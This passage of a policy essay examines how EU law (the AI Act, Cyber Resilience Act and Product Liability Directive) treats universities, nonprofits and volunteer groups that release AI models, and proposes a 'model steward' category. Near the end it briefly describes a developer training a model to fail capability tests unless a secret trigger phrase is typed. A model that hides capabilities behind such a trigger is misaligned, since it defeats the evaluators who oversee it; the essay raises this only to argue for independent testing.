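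The second release is better evidence than these estimates because its developers had already dealt with the EU's duties once, and ten months later they published a larger set of documents for a more complex model. However, they had a national supercomputer and a law firm to help them, which few universities have.

### Who has published summaries

Small developers were the first to comply with the duty to summarise training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, none from a major company. In March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that four providers, all with small or open-source models, had published summaries.

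The same researchers have since found 80 summaries, which they list in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. They have graded 64 of them for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. The table gives the grades for the noncommercial developers and three companies.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
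|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Instruct 1.1 | A | B+ |
| SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation | Bielik v3 11B Instruct | B+ | C+ |
| Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | PLLuM-12B | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
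| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

All six noncommercial summaries earned at least a B+ for transparency. Only 7 of the 58 company summaries did, and most of those seven came from small firms. OpenLLM France is a borderline case because a company, LINAGORA, started this open-source community.

These grades are good evidence that a noncommercial developer can meet this duty, but not that the average one can, since those who published may be the ones who find disclosure easiest. A project that already shares its data has few secrets to protect and little extra to write. The grades also measure only documentation, so they don't show whether a model is safe.

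The AI Accountability Lab also lists 46 models, all from companies, that appear to need a summary but for which its researchers found none. The list is preliminary, however, and neither Ai2 nor EleutherAI appears anywhere on the page. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, after the duties began, and trained it with about ten times the compute at which the Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose. If Ai2 is a provider, it must publish a summary. It may believe that it is not a provider, or it may have published a summary that the researchers did not find.

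### The code of practice and the first information requests

Noncommercial developers have shown little interest in the EU's voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 28 full signatories by April 2026, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include Ai2, EleutherAI, the Swiss AI Initiative or any university. The Apertus developers answered "no" to the template's question about whether they had signed, but they published their own code-of-practice document.

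The Commission promises signatories of the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, but few of the developers who most need that certainty have signed. This does not show that they are avoiding the law, because the code is only one way to comply, and its transparency chapter mostly covers documents that open-source developers need not write.

It is not public whether any university or nonprofit received one of the AI Office's first requests for information. The office sent them on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak describes the recipients as more than 30 AI companies, which suggests that few if any were noncommercial, though journalists may use "companies" loosely. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients in her comments reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande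 aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the requests evidently also went to providers of less powerful models. A small nonprofit could therefore receive a request in future, and it would have to spend time on a careful answer even if it had done nothing wrong.

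### The comparison with data protection law

Wernick and Meding expect the AI Act to affect research partly because the GDPR did. They cite four works on the GDPR, but none of the findings they report is a count of abandoned projects:

- Peloquin and colleagues (2020) analysed the legal obstacles to reusing biomedical data.
- Lawlor (2023) described difficulties for cancer research.
- Greene and colleagues (2019) examined the consequences for data scientists.
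- Davey and colleagues (2022) surveyed people at an Irish teaching hospital. Only about a sixth of the doctors said they were "very familiar" with the GDPR.

The first three sources give good reasons to think that the GDPR made some research harder. The survey is less relevant because it measured what doctors knew, not whether they gave up any research. Low awareness could reduce deterrence, since a law cannot discourage people who have never heard of it, but it could also increase deterrence if researchers overestimate what the law forbids or leave every decision to a cautious lawyer.

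The comparison between the GDPR and the AI Act is only partly convincing. Both apply to developers outside the EU, and both have research provisions that are open to dispute. But the GDPR affects almost any study that uses information about identifiable people, including routine medical research, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models affect only those who supply a model trained with a large amount of compute. Medical researchers also depend on other institutions to share patient records, so one hospital's refusal can stop a project, whereas a university that has trained its own model can usually decide whether to publish it.

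The comparison works better for university hospitals that build diagnostic systems. They handle patient data, already need several approvals, and will face the Act's duties for high-risk products from August 2028. Any deterrent effect on them may not appear for years.

Wernick and Meding estimate that the probability of the Act influencing research "could be higher than 50%", a judgement based on the history of the GDPR rather than a measurement. The claim is modest because influence need not mean deterrence. The Apertus developers designed their data filters partly to comply with the Act, so it has already influenced research in the ordinary sense of the word, but they still released the model.

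### Withheld models and cautious lawyers

The clearest documented case of a developer withholding a model involves a company. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the company was worried about the GDPR, not the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied people living in the EU the right to use the multimodal models directly.

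Academics in the EU therefore lost lawful access to weights that their American colleagues could study. This supports Li's general point that rules for companies can indirectly harm universities. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act. Meta also had an interest in pressing the EU to relax its rules.

Wernick and Meding predict that university legal departments will "err on the side of caution" about publishing models. This is plausible because a lawyer may be blamed for approving a release that leads to a fine, but hardly anyone will complain about a blocked release because few people will know the model exists. The maximum fine of €15 million makes refusal easier to defend, even though a university is very unlikely to be fined that much. However, Wernick and Meding give no example of a legal department that blocked a release.

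Legal caution could also lead academics to delay a model, leave out its web demonstration or choose a research-only licence. Wernick and Meding's advice points towards the last two. A study could look for such changes by comparing the licences and demonstrations of academic models before and after August 2025, with smaller models that the duties do not cover as a control group. If research-only licences had become more common only among the larger models, that would be better evidence of a chilling effect than further predictions.

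## Legal categories designed for noncommercial developers

Volunteers and charities write much of the ordinary software that companies build into their products. To settle who is responsible for its security, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 created a category called the open-source software steward for organisations that look after free software, with light duties and no fines. A similar category would suit a foundation that maintains AI models. It would do less about a dangerous model, because a software steward can fix a fault after release, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old copy.

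### The open-source software steward

The Act sets security rules for "products with digital elements", roughly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely and normally fix their vulnerabilities for at least five years. The Act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically gives sustained support to the development of specific free and open-source products and ensures their viability. The products must be intended for commercial activities, such as use in other companies' products.

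A steward need not be a charity. Rybczynska (2025), in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act*, lists foundations, nonprofits and companies that support open-source projects without directly selling them. Article 24 gives all of them the same duties:

- **Policy:** write and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities.
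- **Cooperation:** work with the authorities to reduce risks when they ask, and show them the policy.
- **Vulnerabilities:** report those that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that the steward takes part in development.
- **Incidents:** report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and tell users about them.

Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot impose a fine. A manufacturer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission calls the stewards' regime "light-touch and tailor-made".

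Stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the category works. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, sending a first warning within 24 hours. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) notes that a manufacturer may trace a vulnerability to an open-source component and ask the project for help. Volunteers may therefore get more urgent requests well before they or their steward have any legal duties.

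### A clearer commercial line

The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act define "making available on the market" in almost the same words, and both definitions include the phrase "in the course of a commercial activity". Only the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble explains what that phrase means for free software.

Supplying open-source software is not commercial if the manufacturer does not monetise it. It does not matter who paid for the development, and regular releases do not by themselves make the supply commercial. A nonprofit's development work is also noncommercial if the organisation spends all its earnings after costs on nonprofit aims. Signs of monetisation include charging a price, using the software to sell other services, and requiring personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

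If Ai2's Olmo models were ordinary software, these rules would remove most of the doubt about Ai2's status. Its steady output and Google's payments for other work would matter little. Ai2 would probably be a steward, because it maintains Olmo and lets companies build on it. A court could look to these rules when interpreting the AI Act, but the preamble limits them to "the purposes of this Regulation", so a university cannot rely on them when it publishes a model.

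The Commission added detail in non-binding guidance on 27 July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a project belongs to the people or organisations that publish it and control its releases, and people who only contribute code are not responsible for it. A donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs, unless donating is in effect the price of access. A company that offers both a paid and a free version is a steward for the free one, while an individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

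Companies that build free components into their products have the remaining duties. They must take care that a component does not weaken the product's security, report any vulnerability they find to its maintainers, fix it in their own product and share the fix. This is a sensible exchange, because the maintainers get repairs from companies that have used their work for free. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), the German computer science society, reports that about 73% of German companies use open-source components, and that only about half of them help to develop such software.

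### Who pays when free software causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive draws a similar line for compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

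The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market unless the upload is commercial.

Suppose a company sells a medication app built on a university's open model, and the app recommends a dose that puts a user in hospital. Under the directive, the user can claim compensation from the company even if the fault came from the model, but not from the university if it published the model noncommercially. Holding the company liable is reasonable because it decided to use the model for medicine, could have tested the doses and can buy insurance. But the company was less able to prevent a fault that came from the training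 data, and the directive gives the university no reason to look for one.

The line is less clear for a public body that runs a system itself. The directive's preamble says that a free product can still be commercial, such as one made for a service "financed by public funds". A university hospital that builds a diagnostic system for its own patients might therefore be liable as a manufacturer, even if it charges them nothing.

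The directive's text also fits models imperfectly. It refers to AI systems, and it excludes mere information, including source code on its own. A developer would have a weak argument that a working model's weights are only information, because the preamble's reason for covering software is that running it can cause damage, which is also true of a model.

Under the directive, discrimination and invasion of privacy are not by themselves grounds for a claim, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system must use other laws. If someone runs a free model at home and injures a neighbour with its help, the neighbour may have no manufacturer to sue, but could still sue that person or try to prove under national law that the model's developer was at fault.

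### What a model steward would owe

Legislators could adapt the steward category for AI by giving noncommercial developers a short list of duties instead of those that providers have. They would have to change the category in two ways.

A model steward's most important duties must come before release, because someone who runs a model to help plan an attack doesn't want a safer version. With other software, a vulnerability usually harms the person running it, so that person wants the fix and will install it.

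The software steward's definition also covers only products meant for commercial activities. That limit is reasonable for security flaws, which do the most damage in widely sold products. But a model could help someone make a weapon even if no company used it. The definition of a model steward should therefore cover any legal person that publishes or maintains a general-purpose model without monetising it.

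| | Software steward | Possible model steward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Secure development and handling of vulnerabilities | How it chooses data and decides on release |
| Records | The policy | The policy, plus a short note on data, training compute, tests and any model it started from |
| Faults | Report exploited vulnerabilities | Accept reports from outsiders, post warnings beside each version, report serious harm |
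| Incidents | Report severe attacks on development systems | Report theft of unreleased weights or tampering with published ones |
| Tests before release | None | Tests for dangerous capabilities, if a cheap first check gives cause for concern |
| Fines | None | None, except for skipping a required test or hiding its results |

The exception in the last row is important because an order to correct a mistake is no use once a developer has published a dangerous model without testing it. Such an order is enough when a developer fails to update its policy, because that does little harm.

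#### A foundation that maintains a model family

In the easiest case, a foundation with, say, a €4 million budget publishes a new version of its model every year. It has staff to answer reports and can correct the faults of one version in the next. If it learned that a version gave dangerous medical advice, it could post a warning, publish a better version and tell the companies it knows are using the old one. A half-time employee for this work would cost €50,000 a year, a little over 1% of the budget.

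If the foundation is a provider under the AI Act, stewardship would require some things that the open-source exemption does not, such as a note on its tests and a response to users' reports. In return, the foundation would no longer face fines of up to €15 million or need a lawyer to tell it whether its releases are commercial.

A company might set up such a foundation to publish its open models and claim the same protection. The test in German copyright law would help prevent this, because an organisation would lose steward status if a company had both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The Cyber Resilience Act has no such safeguard, since even a company can be the steward of the free version of its own product.

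#### A university that releases one model and moves on

The definition of a software steward requires sustained support, so it would exclude this university. That may be acceptable for a small program, but it is a serious gap for models, because people may keep using the university's model for years after the doctoral student who trained it has left.

Most of the duties should attach to the release. Before uploading the weights, the university would write the note, run any test it needed and name a contact. It would also state when support ends. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to announce the end of support and to warn users before ceasing operations. After support ends, the university would only have to keep the note, which its library could do for ten years at almost no cost.

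Universities may need help even with this. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (Parolini, 2025) describes a 2025 workshop for research software engineers where almost 70% of those who answered the question said their institution gave no training or advice on software licences. The respondents were self-selected, but an institution that cannot advise on licences is unlikely to have anyone ready to write a release policy.

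#### A volunteer group with no legal personality

Only a legal person can be a steward, so a group of volunteers on a chat server cannot be one. The same problem has already arisen in software. CPANSec, a security group for volunteers who share code in the Perl programming language, told the Commission that its community had no suitable organisation to act as steward. It was considering a nonprofit cooperative owned by the community and its maintainers, and asked the Commission not to assume that every steward is a foundation.

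A group can also join an existing charity. NumFOCUS, a US charity, acts as the legal entity for data-science projects such as NumPy and pandas. Parolini describes one research project's move to NumFOCUS, which took time because universities owned the copyright and had to transfer it to the developers, who could then pass it on. An AI group would find the move easier before it trained a model than afterwards. The charity would also want to know what it was taking on, and protection from most fines would make it more willing to accept the group.

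EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, which suggests that a successful group will often want a legal form anyway. But a group could stay informal to avoid the duties. To prevent this, the law could make the people who control a model's releases personally responsible for the test and the note if no organisation has accepted that responsibility. In a project like BigScience, this would apply to a handful of people rather than all of the more than a thousand participants. It would still be a heavy responsibility for a volunteer, so the law should reserve it for models capable enough to need testing.

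### Other remedies

Legislators could also leave the present categories in place and change who benefits from them, or move some duties to someone else.

| Remedy | Who gains | Who could abuse it | Risk left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected academic release | Students and universities | Company laboratories that also publish papers | Highly capable research models |
| Small-enterprise relief for universities | Universities with modest budgets | Universities that sell products | No new gap, since the duties remain |
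| Duties on hosts | Small developers and regulators | Platforms that favour their own models | Copies shared elsewhere |
| Duties on whoever first commercialises a model | All noncommercial developers | Companies that publish through a friendly nonprofit | Misuse in which no company takes part |
| Duties that rise with capability | Developers of weak models | Developers that rig the tests | Harm that needs little capability |

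#### Protected academic release

Wernick and Meding want legislators to specify when academic publishing triggers duties. The simplest rule would be that publishing a model with a research paper does not place it on the market. This would remove most of the uncertainty for researchers. But company scientists publish at the same conferences, and a company could avoid those duties by attaching a short paper to any model it wanted to give away.

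The Cyber Resilience Act's rule for unfinished software could serve as a template. A manufacturer may release a test version that does not yet comply, provided it is clearly labeled and available only for as long as testing requires. According to the preamble, the manufacturer should carry out a risk assessment first. A similar label would suit a checkpoint from halfway through training, but the time limit would have little effect because people would still have the weights after the test period ended. Safety would therefore depend mainly on the risk assessment, so the protection should not extend to models that fail it.

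#### Small-enterprise relief for universities

The Cyber Resilience Act lets small enterprises use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and authorities cannot fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for a first warning. Universities would benefit from similar help under the AI Act, and the public would lose little because the duties would stay in place.

Legislators need to take more care when reducing large fines. Suppose they let universities pay the lower of €15 million and 3% of their annual budget for breaches of the general-purpose model rules. For a university with a budget of €200 million, the ceiling would fall to €6 million. A university with a budget of €1 billion would gain nothing, because 3% of its budget is €30 million. Basing the ceiling on the project's budget would work better. For a €300,000 project, 3% is €9,000, which would no longer worry a legal department.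 But so small a fine would not deter a university from publishing a dangerous model, so the lower ceiling should apply only to paperwork breaches.

#### Duties on hosts

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as supplying it on the market. Giving model platforms new duties would depart from that approach, although platforms currently have almost no role under the AI Act.

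The argument for giving platforms some duties is that they see every upload and can contact the uploader. But they cannot examine every model. Spending ten minutes on each of the two million models on Hugging Face would take about 330,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 200 people, and ten minutes is far too short to find a dangerous capability. Requiring a completed safety note before upload would take a platform very little work, because software could check that the fields were filled in.

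Larger duties would give platforms a reason to remove anything doubtful, including models that researchers publish to study their flaws. They might also drive some developers to file-sharing networks, where nobody would collect a note or post a warning.

#### Duties on whoever first commercialises a model

Some software developers support making companies responsible for the free components they sell. *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, an opinion piece, argues that producers of physical goods always pay for their components, so an industry that relies on free software should pay to make it secure.

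If only the first company to commercialise an AI model had to assess it, every company would have a reason to wait for another to go first. That company might be a start-up with three employees, and a large competitor could then use its results for free. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this by making each manufacturer responsible for its own product, but many companies may then repeat the same tests.

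The Act also offers a way to share the cost. The Commission may set up voluntary security attestations for free software. A project's developers, its users or the companies that build on it could start or pay for these. If 200 companies each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $4 million in total. They would each pay $500 if they shared one $100,000 evaluation. No such scheme existed for software as of September 2026, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026).

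Public money could also pay for some of this work. The annex to the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) mentions an Open Source Maintenance Instrument to support software on a list of critical dependencies. Adding widely used open models to that list would help their maintainers without giving them new duties. But public money and shared tests wouldn't help much if they came after a dangerous model's weights were public.

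#### Duties that rise with capability

The remaining option is to base testing duties only on what the model can do, regardless of the developer's status. A student, a charity and a company with equally capable models would then have the same duties. This is the only one of the five remedies that reliably covers a highly capable model that a noncommercial developer gives away. It would also free many companies with weak models from paperwork, which is consistent because their models pose no more risk than similar models from a university.

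Measuring capability is the hard part, because tests can be expensive and developers can cheat. If a first check cost $20,000, it would add about 6% to the cost of a university model that took $325,000 of computing. That expense would be disproportionate for small modifications, so the law would need a simpler rule for those, such as requiring developers to say whether their changes were meant to weaken the original model's safeguards. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail the test unless the user typed a secret phrase. Government evaluators with access to the weights would have a better chance of noticing this than the developer's own staff, and a public testing service would spare small developers the cost.

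Capability tests predict some harms poorly. A small image generator can produce intimate pictures of a real person, and a simple scoring system can discriminate against applicants. For these harms, the law still needs bans and duties that depend on how people use a system, regardless of who built it.
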